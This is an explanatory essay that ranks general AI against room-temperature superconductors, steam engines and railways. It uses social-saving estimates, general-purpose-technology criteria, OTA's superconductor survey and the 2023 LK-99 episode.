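# General AI compared with room-temperature superconductors and other transformative technologies

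## What general AI is compared with, and by what standards

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as skilled people. Both those who expect a great deal of it and those who do not compare it with earlier technologies to make their case. The underlying question is whether general AI is one major technology among others, roughly as important as electricity or a room-temperature superconductor, or a different kind of thing.

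Four views of AI's importance relative to other technologies are common, and the lowest ranks it below electricity. The economist Carlota Perez (2024) regards AI as part of a larger technological revolution, not a revolution of its own, and likens it to synthetic materials. She does not count those as a technological revolution either, even though nylon, polystyrene and synthetic rubber were used in every industry, displaced many skills and wrecked the economies of several countries that exported natural materials.

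Other writers rank AI with electricity. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, thinks AI may prove as transformative as steam, electricity and computing, though its full economic effect will take time. Some rank it higher, with the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues that if AI ultimately supplants human labour in most domains, its closest analogues are the Industrial Revolution and the Neolithic Revolution, the change from hunting and gathering to farming.

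Some people rank general AI above all of these technologies because they expect it to produce the other breakthroughs. The mathematician I. J. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind speaks of solving intelligence in order to "solve everything else". *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, from the research group Epoch AI, splits the argument into two steps. First, once AI does all of AI research, AI systems quickly become far better than human experts. Second, enough of these systems could build science-fiction technologies within a couple of years. Epoch AI finds the first step quite plausible but doubts the second, which assumes that a shortage of very able workers is the main thing holding technology back. An Arab News opinion piece, *Will artificial general intelligence really be the 'last invention'?*,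 raises a similar doubt, arguing that getting from an idea to real-world impact is neither quick nor smooth.

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "AI", which covers both systems now in use and systems that do not yet exist. Garfinkel gives AI two rankings in a single chapter, depending on how much human labour it ends up replacing. The comparison can also change with the aspect of AI under discussion. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares AI with nuclear technology for its risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its effect on work and productivity, and with fifty years of computing for its continuity with what came before.

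### General AI and transformative AI

Definitions of general AI vary, which affects the ranking. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, collects several. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which appears to include physical work. METR's own definition covers only non-physical work, and requires AI to automate the vast majority of it at an expert level, including complex projects that last months. The difference is large, since a system that could do every desk job but no nursing, building or farming would leave much of the economy to humans. Google DeepMind's 2023 framework grades systems on five levels, from matching unskilled people to outperforming all skilled ones, rather than setting a single threshold.

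METR also lists definitions based on economic results, such as $100 billion in profits or growth in world output of 10% a year. These are no use for comparing technologies. If nothing counts as general AI until the world economy grows by 10% a year, then general AI outranks electricity by definition, and we learn nothing about AI from the comparison. A better definition specifies what general AI can do and leaves its effects to be determined separately.

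A separate term covers the effects. Transformative AI is AI that brings about a change comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Because it leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, under which AI is transformative if it fits any of these descriptions:

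- It could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned over half of the world's wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

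Karnofsky thought that general AI would probably meet the wage test and so would probably be transformative. But a system that was superb at a few important sciences and poor at everything else could be transformative without being general.

The description about scientists matters most for ranking AI against other discoveries, because it lets AI qualify by speeding up another transformative technology. Karnofsky listed other candidates for the next great transition, including extremely cheap and clean energy, radically better manufacturing, and biology advanced enough to modify the human body and brain at will. Karnofsky added that strong progress in AI could bring unexpectedly fast progress on almost any of them, possibly on several at once. If an AI system discovers a room-temperature superconductor, the two technologies are no longer simply competitors, and crediting the superconductor's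 full value to both would count it twice. It would be fairer to credit AI with the value of having the material sooner than people would have found it by themselves.

Readers often think Karnofsky's definition is milder than it is. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, blames the popular phrase "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much smaller change. To show the intended scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The shift after the first Industrial Revolution was far larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the "second" and "third" industrial revolutions, which people associate with electricity and computers. On these measures, calling a technology "as big as the Industrial Revolution" is a much stronger claim than calling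 it "as big as electricity".

### Three levels of transformation

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has called AI "more profound than fire or electricity". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, quote the remark and ask what it would mean. They say a transformative technology must cause practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group could undo, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. Electricity meets this requirement because removing it now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life. Technologies that meet it can still differ in breadth, which is how many parts of life they change, and in extremity, which is how large the changes are, and these differences give three levels of transformative change.

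| Level | What it requires | Example from history | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain | Nuclear weapons and warfare | Drone swarms, mass surveillance |
| Transformative | Change broad enough to reach most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Practical language interfaces across the economy |
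| Radically transformative | Change that is also extreme enough to shift measures of human progress radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together do most economically relevant tasks |

The labels are easy to confuse. Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's top level, but they use "transformative" alone for their middle level, which means an impact about as large as electricity's.

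Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also note that no single technology exemplifies the top level. Historians do not agree that steam power alone caused the Industrial Revolution, which seems to have come from a cluster of technologies together with other changes in society. Comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution therefore means comparing a technology with an era. They think AI may be a special case because it is less a single technology than a method that yields a cluster of them, from language processing to robotics. That is a reason to take the comparison seriously, but the same could be said of software and electronics, and neither has reached the top level.

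The middle level overlaps with an older idea from economics, the general-purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave three criteria for one in 1995, and Jovanovic and Rousseau use them to compare the age of electricity with the age of computers. The technology must spread to most sectors, improve over time so that it keeps getting cheaper for its users, and prompt further inventions, such as new products, processes and ways of organising a business. Most sectors don't use nuclear weapons, so they sit on the narrow level despite their enormous effect on relations between states.

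Economists have classed AI as a general-purpose technology for some time. Trajtenberg (2017) did so five years before ChatGPT, in *AI as the next GPT* ("GPT" here means general-purpose technology, not the family of AI models). In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) examined adoption, related innovations and the pace of improvement. They concluded that generative AI meets all three criteria, but allow that it may turn out no more important than earlier information technology.

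The criteria for a general-purpose technology set only a minimum, so technologies that meet them can differ greatly in the size of their effects. The list that Baily and colleagues reproduce includes writing, the steam engine and electricity, but also the waterwheel and lean production, a late twentieth-century method of running factories with little waste. Economists argued for years about how computers ranked among these technologies. Robert Gordon held in 2000 that information technology did not measure up to electricity, while Jovanovic and Rousseau concluded that the two eras were similar. Calling AI a general-purpose technology identifies the kind of effects to look for, but not their size.

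### Six standards of comparison

Magnitude needs a yardstick, and people who rank technologies use several, often without naming the one they have in mind. Six of them do most of the work:

- Cost saved: the extra cost a society would bear if it had to do without the technology and use the next best one.
- Contribution to growth: the part of a period's economic growth that economists can assign to the technology through growth accounting, which splits growth into the parts due to labour, capital and productivity.
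- Change in the growth rate itself: whether output goes on growing faster, or only reaches a higher level and then resumes its old pace.
- Lives supported or endangered: how many people the technology keeps alive, and how many it could kill.
- Effect on further invention: whether the technology makes research itself cheaper or faster, in which case economists call it an invention of a method of invention.
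- Effect on the long-run future: whether the technology changes the course of civilisation in ways that last, and how much leverage people acting early have over the outcome.

Many of the larger claims about AI depend on the distinction between a higher level of output and a higher rate of growth. Baily and colleagues illustrate it with three inventions. The light bulb made workplaces brighter and safer, and productivity grew faster while firms were installing it. Once every workplace had bulbs, output per hour stayed higher but its growth fell back to the old rate. The electric dynamo did more, because it let firms rearrange their factories and design new processes, each of which brought its own temporary boost. A long enough series of overlapping boosts looks like faster growth for decades. The compound microscope made research itself more productive, and a tool that makes discovery easier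 can raise the growth rate for as long as the discoveries continue.

The six standards measure different things, such as pounds saved and people fed, and cannot all be converted into a common unit. A technology can endanger many lives yet have little effect on national income. Some rankings, such as Nate Silver's ten-level "technological Richter scale", combine everything into one judgement. This is convenient, but two people can then give the same technology different scores without being able to tell whether they disagree about the technology or about how much each standard should count.

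### Social saving and the share rule

Cost saved is the standard with the most developed method behind it. Economists call it social saving, and the economic historian Robert Fogel devised it in the early 1960s to value American railways. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, a survey of the method, gives the formula:

social saving = (old price − new price) × quantity used after the innovation

If a million people each buy something for $8 that used to cost $10, the social saving is $2 million. Economists usually state the social saving as a percentage of national income. It can include benefits that the national accounts leave out, such as an hour saved on a leisure trip, if economists can estimate what the traveller would have paid to save the hour.

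The formula depends on the next best alternative, so everyone can use a technology that adds little value. Fogel pointed out that if railways had been a perfect substitute for existing forms of transport and only a tiny fraction cheaper, they would still have taken over the traffic while being worth very little to society. Spread, the first criterion for a general-purpose technology, therefore cannot measure importance.

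Crafts (2004), in *Social Savings as a Measure of The Contribution of a New Technology*, compares social saving with growth accounting. Growth accounting counts the return on all the capital invested in a new technology as part of that technology's contribution. Social saving leaves this return out because without railways, for example, the same money would have earned a normal return elsewhere. Growth accounting therefore gives a higher figure, and the gap is largest for technologies that attract a lot of investment.

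Dividing the social saving by national income gives a rule of thumb, the share rule, in which the gain in output is roughly the share of spending affected times the proportional cut in cost. If an economy spends 5% of its income on transport and a new engine cuts the cost of transport by 20%, the gain is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1% of income. Crafts derives an exact version, in which the gain equals the percentage rise in the industry's productivity times the industry's share of GDP after the change. This gives the same answer here if people use no more transport than before. Transport's share falls to 4% of income, the drop in price from 100 to 80 implies a 25% rise in productivity, and 25% of 4% is 1%.

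A technology that affects only a small part of spending can save at most that part. If the engine made that same amount of transport free, the gain would be 5% of income. A technology that cut costs by 20% across half of all spending would save 10%. Judged by cost saved, then, the case for ranking general AI above electricity depends heavily on how much of the economy it would reach, and much less on how capable it is at any one task.

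The rule works best for modest price changes. When a price collapses, people buy far more than they would have at the old price, but social saving values every purchase as if the buyer would have paid the old price. Leunig calculates the error for a product on which people spend the same total whatever its price. The true gain to consumers is 95% of the social saving after a 10% price cut, 69% when the price halves, and only 26% when it falls to a tenth. Since the cost of some cognitive work could fall by much more than that, a simple social saving estimate for AI might be several times too high.

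Other errors make the formula understate a technology's benefits. It treats a new technology as a cheaper version of an old one, so it misses whatever the old one could not do at any price, such as travel at the speed of a train. It also omits most effects on other industries. Crafts cites simulations in which the full benefits of a transport improvement, after firms have moved closer together in response, exceed the conventional estimate by up to half. The formula also leaves out the benefit of making discoveries earlier, which is the effect that the people who rank AI highest care about.

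### A pair of technologies that changes places

The choice of standard reverses the ranking of steam engines and turnpikes in Britain around 1800. Turnpikes were roads that local trusts maintained with the tolls they charged. Leunig reports the social saving, or cost saved, from each technology. Nick von Tunzelmann put the saving from all steam engines in 1800 at about 0.2% of GDP, with James Watt's improvements responsible for around half of that. Dan Bogart found that turnpikes had raised total property income by 11% by 1815. Since property income was about 15% of national income, the social saving from turnpikes was at least 0.11 × 0.15, or 1.65% of national income. By this standard, turnpikes saved Britain roughly eight times as much as steam engines did.

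The order reverses when the technologies are ranked by their effect on further invention, with steam power above turnpikes. Steam power later drove textile mills, railways and ships, and the standard lists of general-purpose technologies include it but not turnpikes. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, finds that steam had a big effect on productivity, but only after a substantial lag. Crafts also argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was a new method of invention, not fast productivity growth at the time.

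Leunig warns against relying too heavily on the eight-to-one figure. Different scholars produced the two estimates, for different years and on different assumptions. The year 1800 was also very early for steam, when Watt's engines supplied only about 12,000 horsepower in the whole country. The estimate for steam would have been much larger for a later year. Measuring by cost saved also favours improvements that are adopted quickly. By Leunig's rough calculation, Ford's production line for the Model T was worth about 1% of American GDP in 1916, less than a decade after its introduction. That is five times von Tunzelmann's figure for all steam engines in Britain in 1800.

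The date of measurement can matter as much as the standard. A small saving early in a technology's life is weak evidence that its eventual effect will be small, and no evidence that it will be large, since many technologies start small and stay that way. Muehlhauser suggests that the Industrial Revolution's effect may have been all but certain by 1810, when most of it had yet to happen. An economist who ranked technologies that year by the costs they saved would probably have put roads first.

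## Room-temperature superconductors

Economic historians could value turnpikes and steam engines from records of how people used them. Nobody has yet made a room-temperature superconductor that works outside a laboratory press, so anyone who ranks it against general AI has to forecast how people would use it. This is easier than it sounds because superconductors that need cooling have existed for more than a century, and engineers have already tried them in most of the uses enthusiasts propose.

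### What makes a superconductor useful

In an ordinary wire, moving electrons scatter off vibrating atoms and flaws in the metal, losing some of their energy as heat. In a superconductor below its critical temperature, electrons form pairs that move together without scattering, and the resistance falls to zero. The Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the effect in 1911, in mercury a few degrees above absolute zero. Luo (2025), in *Hunting for Room Temperature Superconductors*, adds to the definition that a superconductor also expels magnetic fields, which physicists call the Meissner effect. Experimenters need this second test because a faulty electrical contact can look like zero resistance.

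Physicists give critical temperatures in kelvin (K), measured from absolute zero (−273 °C). Room temperature is about 300 K. Liquid nitrogen boils at 77 K and liquid helium at about 4 K, and nitrogen is much easier to work with as a coolant.

Heat, strong magnetic fields and large currents all break up the electron pairs. Every superconductor therefore has a critical temperature, a critical field and a critical current, and the last two are very small just below the critical temperature. A material with a critical temperature of 300 K would be of little practical use in a 300 K room. *Introduction to High-Temperature Superconductivity for Solid State Chemists* (2026) therefore puts the practical target at 400 K or more. Even that may not be enough, because in the kind of superconductor that engineers use, a strong magnetic field passes through the material in thin threads called vortices.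 Heat sets these vortices moving, which uses up energy and brings back resistance.

The material must also be easy to turn into wire. *Applications of Superconductivity*, part of a 1990 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, compares two older materials on this point. Niobium-tin has a critical temperature of about 18 K, compared with about 10 K for niobium-titanium, and tolerates higher currents and magnetic fields. But niobium-tin is brittle and niobium-titanium is ductile, so niobium-titanium became the standard material for magnets, even though it needs more cooling. It still took about ten years to get from the discovery of good niobium-titanium alloys to a sophisticated cable.

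Some specialists do not require a superconductor to work at room temperature. *Towards the discovery of high critical magnetic field superconductors* (2026) specifies a material that can run safely at about 20 K, tolerates fields of about 10 tesla (a typical hospital scanner uses 1.5) and is ductile enough for wire. Such a low operating temperature is acceptable partly because cooling has become routine. According to *Roadmap on Nanoscale Superconductivity for Quantum Technologies* (2026), industry can now cool superconductors even to liquid-helium temperatures with compact and cost-effective equipment. This lowers the social saving from a room-temperature superconductor, because in many uses the next best alternative is a cold superconductor rather than copper.

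### Where the search stands

Superconductors have two temperature records, one for any pressure and one for normal pressure. The any-pressure record has reached room temperature. In *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2025) squeezed an alloy of lanthanum and scandium and a compound that releases hydrogen between two diamonds, and heated them with a laser. This produced a hydride, a compound of metal and hydrogen, that began to superconduct at between 271 and 298 K (25 °C) under pressures of 195 to 266 gigapascals, roughly two to two and a half million times atmospheric pressure.

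The team reports thirteen successful runs, and a strong magnetic field lowered the critical temperature, as expected in a superconductor. But the samples were only 10 to 20 micrometres across, too small for a direct measurement of the Meissner effect. The evidence for superconductivity in high-pressure hydrides in general is also disputed. *Review on zero-resistance phenomena in mixed phases* (2026) describes one attempt to reproduce the sulphur hydride result, in which no high-temperature transition appeared at pressures up to 192 gigapascals. In another experiment, lanthanum hydride samples lost much of their hydrogen over several weeks, yet samples with very different hydrogen contents all lost their resistance near 80 K, which would be odd if the hydrogen-rich compound caused the effect. Neither experiment tested the new lanthanum-scandium material, but both are reasons to wait for other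 laboratories to repeat the 298 K result.

Even if a hydride is confirmed to superconduct at room temperature, it can't be used in power lines if it needs the pressure of a diamond press. Hydrides that need less pressure have so far had much lower critical temperatures. *Superconducting Hydride Mg2RhH6 Experimentally Achieved at Lower Pressure* (2026) describes one that chemists have made, with a critical temperature of 29 K at 53 gigapascals.

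The record at normal pressure stood at 133 K from 1993 until this year. Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, raised it to 151 K (−122 °C) by using pressure only to prepare the material. They compressed a copper oxide containing mercury to raise its critical temperature, cooled it to 4.2 K and then quickly released the pressure. Strain and defects in the crystal seem to preserve part of the increase. The increase is fragile, however. One sample's critical temperature dropped from 147 to 143 K after the sample had warmed to room temperature. Another sample showed signs of superconductivity at 172 K, but the team could not reproduce the result.

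| Year | Material | Critical temperature | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Mercury | 4.2 K | Normal |
| 1974 | Niobium-germanium | 23 K | Normal |
| 1987 | Yttrium-barium copper oxide | 93 K | Normal |
| 1993 | Mercury-barium-calcium copper oxide | 133 K | Normal |
| 2019 | Lanthanum hydride | 250–260 K | 180–190 gigapascals |
| 2025 | Lanthanum-scandium hydride | 298 K | 260 gigapascals |
| 2026 | The 1993 material after pressure quenching | 151 K | Normal |

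Nobody appears to have reported a higher figure for either record by late November 2026. The 298 K result has not replaced the older one everywhere. *Physicists Just Set a New World Record For Superconductors* (Irving, 2026) still names lanthanum hydride as the warmest superconductor. Computers increasingly guide the search. Song and colleagues were following a calculated prediction, and *Researchers identify new superconductors, unlocking process that could yield thousands more* (Aalto University, 2026) describes two more superconductors found using machine learning.

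Researchers involved in the record results are cautious about products. Lee (2026) asked several of them about the prospects for *How Close Are We to Superconductors That Are Actually Practical?* Hanyu Liu, a co-author of the 298 K paper, thinks a room-temperature, normal-pressure superconductor for consumer electronics is unlikely within 10 to 15 years. Liangzi Deng and Paul Chu, who led the 151 K work, said they still had to make the material more stable, produce larger samples and show that wires, tapes or films of it can carry useful currents.

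### What the material would change, use by use

An ideal material would superconduct in a warm room at normal pressure, carry large currents in strong magnetic fields and come as cheap wire. OTA's survey of the older superconductors is still a good guide to what such a material would change, because it separates the cost of the superconductor and its cooling from the cost of everything else in each system.

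Power lines are the most commonly mentioned use. Superconducting cables waste almost no power and can carry far more because heat doesn't limit them. Between 1972 and 1986, Brookhaven National Laboratory built two 115-metre test cables that met all their design objectives. By then, demand for electricity had slowed and utilities no longer wanted such large lines. Cooling with helium made sense only for lines that carried over 5,000 megavolt-amperes, but most utilities wanted 200 to 1,000. Cooled cables also have to go underground, and even conventional underground cables cost about ten times as much as overhead lines. A room-temperature material would remove both problems, and OTA listed overhead lines among the uses that such a material would make far more attractive. Utilities would still have to pay for the new wire and the labour to replace the old.

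Superconducting coils can also store electricity in a magnetic field. They return 90 to 93% of the electricity put in, compared with 70 to 75% for storage that pumps water uphill. OTA found that storage for daily use would be economic only on a huge scale. The coil would be perhaps a kilometre across, cost about $1 billion and have to be set in bedrock to withstand the magnetic forces. Refrigeration used only about 2% of the power, so a coil that needed no cooling would be only slightly more efficient. For cars, OTA judged batteries far superior because they hold much more energy for their size.

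Motors and generators would gain more. Superconducting windings roughly halve the losses of a large motor and can cut its weight by up to 60%. Cooling has restricted them to the largest machines. OTA cites an estimate that helium-cooled motors would compete only above 10,000 horsepower, and nitrogen-cooled ones above 5,000 to 10,000. Without cooling, motors in cars, tools and appliances might gain the same advantages. But the wire would have to carry about 100,000 amperes per square centimetre in a field of 4 to 5 tesla.

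In hospital scanners, by contrast, the superconductor accounts for little of the cost. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) already uses superconducting magnets to produce the strong, steady field it needs. In 1990 a scanner cost about $2 million and its magnet perhaps $350,000, so even a free magnet would have cut the price by less than a fifth. OTA expected a nitrogen-cooled magnet to take about $10 off a $700 scan. In magnetically levitated trains, the magnets and their refrigeration made up an even smaller share, 1 to 2% of the system's cost, while the track made up 60 to 90%. OTA concluded that even a room-temperature superconductor would not substantially change the prospects for these trains in the United States.

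OTA estimated that magnet refrigeration would make up less than 1% of a fusion reactor's construction costs, so it expected little benefit from warmer superconductors. This reasoning leaves out the value of stronger magnets, which allow a smaller reactor, but a high critical temperature helps only indirectly in making magnets stronger.

*The dream may be dead, but here's how LK-99 would've changed AI*, an article in The Decoder, quotes a researcher who expected room-temperature superconductors to be used first in the connections inside supercomputers, because most of a supercomputer's power goes into moving data between operations. This could save a lot of energy without suddenly increasing computing power. Superconducting logic is less likely. IBM dropped its programme in 1983 because it expected ordinary chips to have caught up by the time the technical problems were solved. Quantum computers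 would still need to be cold, since heat disturbs their calculations whether or not the wiring superconducts.

### What the savings would be worth

The electricity lost in the wires is the easiest of these benefits to value. OTA put losses on transmission lines at about 4%, and a figure of about 5% is usual today for the American grid as a whole. In round numbers for the mid-2020s, the United States puts about 4,300 billion kilowatt-hours a year into its grid, customers pay about 13 cents for each one, and GDP is about $30 trillion. The social saving from ending the losses is then:

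4,300 billion kWh × 0.05 × $0.13 ≈ $28 billion a year

$28 billion ÷ $30 trillion ≈ 0.09% of GDP

This is closer to an upper bound than a central estimate. The retail price includes the cost of the grid, which the country would still have to pay. If the lost electricity costs only about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to generate, the saving falls to about $11 billion, or 0.04% of GDP. The estimate also excludes any extra cost of buying and installing superconducting wire instead of conventional wire. OTA pointed out that utilities could cut their losses with thicker conventional conductors, but the lines would be heavier and the towers more expensive. Utilities accept the remaining losses, which suggests that much of the lost power is worth less than the metal needed to save it.

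Superconducting generators would also produce about 0.5% more electricity from the same fuel, according to OTA's figures. If half of all electricity runs through motors that waste a tenth of it, and superconductors halve the waste in every motor, that would save another 2.5%. Adding the avoided line losses brings the total to 8% of the electricity supply, worth $45 billion a year at retail prices, or 0.15% of GDP. Including wider effects as large as the highest in Crafts's transport simulations would raise the total to a little over 0.2% of GDP.

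For the total to reach 1% of GDP, or $300 billion a year, the remaining uses would have to be worth about $255 billion, more than five times as much as all these electricity savings. By the share rule, that would take about a 20% cut in costs across 4 or 5% of the economy, and cheaper motors, vehicles and electronics might conceivably add up to that. Cheaper electricity alone would be very unlikely to be enough. Americans spend a little under 2% of GDP on electricity, so superconductors would have to cut the whole bill by about half to save 1%.

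Saving 10% of GDP would mean saving $3 trillion a year, more than five times what the country spends on electricity. Superconductors would have to cut costs by 20% across half of the economy, or by half across a fifth of it, and none of the known uses comes near this. Judged by cost savings, a room-temperature superconductor could plausibly rank with other valuable inventions, but ranking it with electricity assumes uses beyond those listed.

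### Uses that nobody has thought of

Perhaps one should count on unforeseen uses. OTA thought it plausible that the biggest uses of the new superconductors of the 1980s were still unknown, and the history of MRI supports the idea. When engineers developed modern superconducting wire in the 1960s, no one could have predicted that hospitals would become its main commercial market. MRI scanners also depended on advances in chemistry, imaging and fast computing. As late as 1982, experts expected superconducting magnets to be too costly and unreliable for MRI, but by 1990 these magnets had over 95% of the market.

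MRI, the main unforeseen use of superconductors so far, gives an idea of how much another might be worth. Americans now have about 40 million MRI scans a year. If each is worth $1,000 more than the next best way of getting the same information, the total is $40 billion, or about 0.13% of GDP, which is about as much as the electricity savings. For MRI to be worth 1% of GDP, the average scan would have to be worth $7,500 more than the alternative. Some scans certainly are, such as those that catch a tumour early, but a large share are for knee and back pain.

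On these figures, room-temperature superconductors would need seven or eight unforeseen uses as large as MRI to reach 1% of GDP, and about 75 to reach 10%. They might well have more such uses than earlier superconductors did, because far more inventors could work with a material that doesn't need liquid helium. OTA expected them to open up entirely new markets in consumer and household goods. A single unforeseen use could also be much larger than MRI. But the possibility of unforeseen uses applies at least as much to general AI, so allowing for them raises both estimates and changes the ranking only if there is some reason to expect larger ones from superconductors.

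### The breakthrough of 1986–87

The field has had one breakthrough of the kind enthusiasts hope for, long enough ago to see the result. In 1986, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found signs of superconductivity at unexpectedly high temperatures in a copper oxide ceramic. In 1987, Chu and colleagues reached 93 K with a related material, which meant liquid nitrogen could replace liquid helium as the coolant. In its 1990 forecast, OTA assumed that materials operating near 77 K would improve gradually.

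| When OTA expected significant use | Sectors | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | Defence, space, electronics, communications | Buyers pay for performance, and small devices need only thin films |
| 2000–2005 | Medicine, industry | Cooling is a sizeable cost, but many uses need better wire |
| After 2005 | Particle physics, electric power, transport | The superconductor is a small part of the cost, and a failure could be disastrous |

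OTA thought that large-scale uses were "probably 20 years away, if feasible at all", which now looks slightly optimistic. In 2026, nearly forty years after the discovery, Hanyu Liu still described wider use in power grids to Lee as a future development. Adoption in particle physics has also been slow. *HTS Potential and Needs for Future Accelerator Magnets* (2025) reports that the main European and American magnet research programmes initially focused on the older superconductors, which need lower temperatures, and that work towards a proposed muon collider has only recently given the newer ones priority. Among smaller applications, companies did sell sensors and microwave filters to specialised buyers, but there has been no mass market comparable to the one for semiconductors.

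OTA's largest oversight was probably fusion. It had found that warmer magnets would save almost nothing on refrigeration. Engineers later found it more useful to cool the copper oxides far below their critical temperature, where they tolerate much stronger magnetic fields than the older materials. In 2021 Commonwealth Fusion Systems and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a large magnet of this kind at 20 tesla. OTA had noted that operation at 20 to 30 K might allow uses that were impossible with the older superconductors, but it did not connect this with fusion. If fusion power succeeds, it could be the important use that OTA did not foresee. Fusion has not yet supplied commercial electricity, and the magnets are only one of its problems.

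The 1987 breakthrough made cooling cheaper, while a room-temperature superconductor would make it unnecessary. This difference hardly matters for trains and giant storage coils, because refrigeration never held them back, but it matters a great deal for cars and small motors. OTA reported that the car industry did not expect to use superconductors widely unless they worked at ordinary temperatures. The record since 1987 is therefore good evidence of how slowly a new superconductor comes into use in large systems, but weaker evidence about consumer goods.

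### LK-99 and the direct comparison with AI

In July 2023 a team in South Korea announced that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure. Laboratories around the world hurried to make it, and videos of partly levitating fragments spread online. In a forum discussion at the time, *My current LK99 questions*, physicists explained that the evidence was weaker than it looked, because poor electrical contacts can imitate a sudden drop in resistance and some materials repel magnets strongly without superconducting. Monash Lens' *Hopes fade for ‘room-temperature superconductor’ LK-99, but quantum zero-resistance research continues* (2023) reports that LK-99 appeared to be "not a superconductor, and not even a metal".

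For about two weeks during the first year of excitement over ChatGPT, though, many people thought they might have to rank such a material against AI. Several put the superconductor first. Fat Tail Investment Research (2023), an investment newsletter, repeated the view that its impact was "probably even bigger than AI". Romero (2023), in *The LK-99 Superconductor Buzz Has Exposed the Trap*, called it a "potentially greater tech discovery" and used it to criticise the hype around generative AI. *The Superconductor Flap of 2023* (2023) did not compare the material with AI but said that the claim, if true, would be the biggest science news of the century so far, bigger even than the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Scientific American noted that many people had presented such a material as a cure for climate change.

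These rankings mix several standards, including scientific importance and economic value. A true room-temperature superconductor might well have deserved its place above CRISPR as science, but some of the economic claims conflict with OTA's survey. The newsletter called superconductors "the perfect batteries" and imagined phones that rarely need charging, although superconducting coils store far less energy for their size than batteries do. It also promised quantum computers in every home and trains from New York to Los Angeles in under an hour, but a room-temperature superconductor would do little to bring about either.

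People who worried about the risks of general AI argued more carefully. Some hoped that LK-99 would compete with it. One commenter suggested that a large new source of growth might give investors and inventors who wanted rapid progress an alternative to more capable AI, and might leave everyone more time to think. Another idea was that cheap superconducting magnets could shrink brain scanners to the size of a helmet. Researchers could then study what happens in their own brains when they think well or badly about how to make AI safe.

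Other commenters doubted almost every step of this argument. One pointed out that people can already collect a great deal of brain-scan data, and thought that even a hundred times more would make no particular difference to AI research. Another doubted that a scanner could detect things like self-deception. The helmet would also need far more than a room-temperature superconductor, since a useful scanner requires a strong and very uniform magnetic field, and in 1990 the magnet accounted for less than a fifth of the machine's cost.

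On the question of which technology would arrive first, one commenter argued that room-temperature superconductors depended on general AI more than the reverse. Even if LK-99 were real, it might be as hard to mass-produce as graphene, a form of carbon that attracted great attention and then took years to find uses. Rewiring the grid with human labour could take 50 years and would save about 6% on long-distance transmission. Superconducting chips would have to start again from the densities of the 1970s while silicon kept improving. Each of these projects needed more skilled work, in factories, on power lines or in laboratories, which the commenter expected general AI and good robots to supply.

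That argument assumes that AI would come with capable robots, since a system confined to cognitive work cannot string cables. It also assumes that labour is the main constraint, but OTA found that weak demand and the cost of capital had stopped several projects that worked. Still, it identifies a difference between the two technologies that their social savings do not show. People have to design, build and install the machines that a superconductor improves, whereas general AI would do part of that work itself.

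The same commenter rejected the hope that a new material would draw money away from AI, arguing that cheaper power and better hardware would raise the return on AI investment by making AI systems slightly cheaper to build and robots more useful. The estimates above suggest that the material would at first have done little to draw investors away from AI or to make AI cheaper, because the savings would have been small, at 0.15% of GDP, and would have arrived over decades as utilities and factories replaced their equipment.

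## Steam power, railways and the Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century and spread to most of the world over the next two hundred years. It changed living standards more than anything before it in recorded history. But the steam engine, its most famous machine, added very little to British economic growth for decades, and railways saved the United States only a few per cent of its national income. Comparing general AI to steam power is therefore a much smaller claim than comparing it to the Industrial Revolution.

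### American railways and the alternatives

Around 1960 many historians believed that railways had made the modern American economy. Walt Rostow's theory of growth, summarised in the Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux*, divided a country's development into five stages with a "take-off" as the turning point, and he thought railways had been decisive in the American take-off. Robert Fogel used social saving to test such claims. In *Railroads in American Economic Growth* (1962), he accepted that railways had clearly beaten canals and rivers for freight, but nobody had measured how much that advantage was worth.

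Fogel asked what it would have cost Americans to move the freight of 1890 without railways. Leunig explains that the answer depends heavily on the alternative. If Americans had only had horse-drawn wagons, railways would have saved more than a third of national income. But the United States also had canals and navigable rivers. For carrying farm produce between regions, where boats were a good substitute, railways saved only about 1% of national income.

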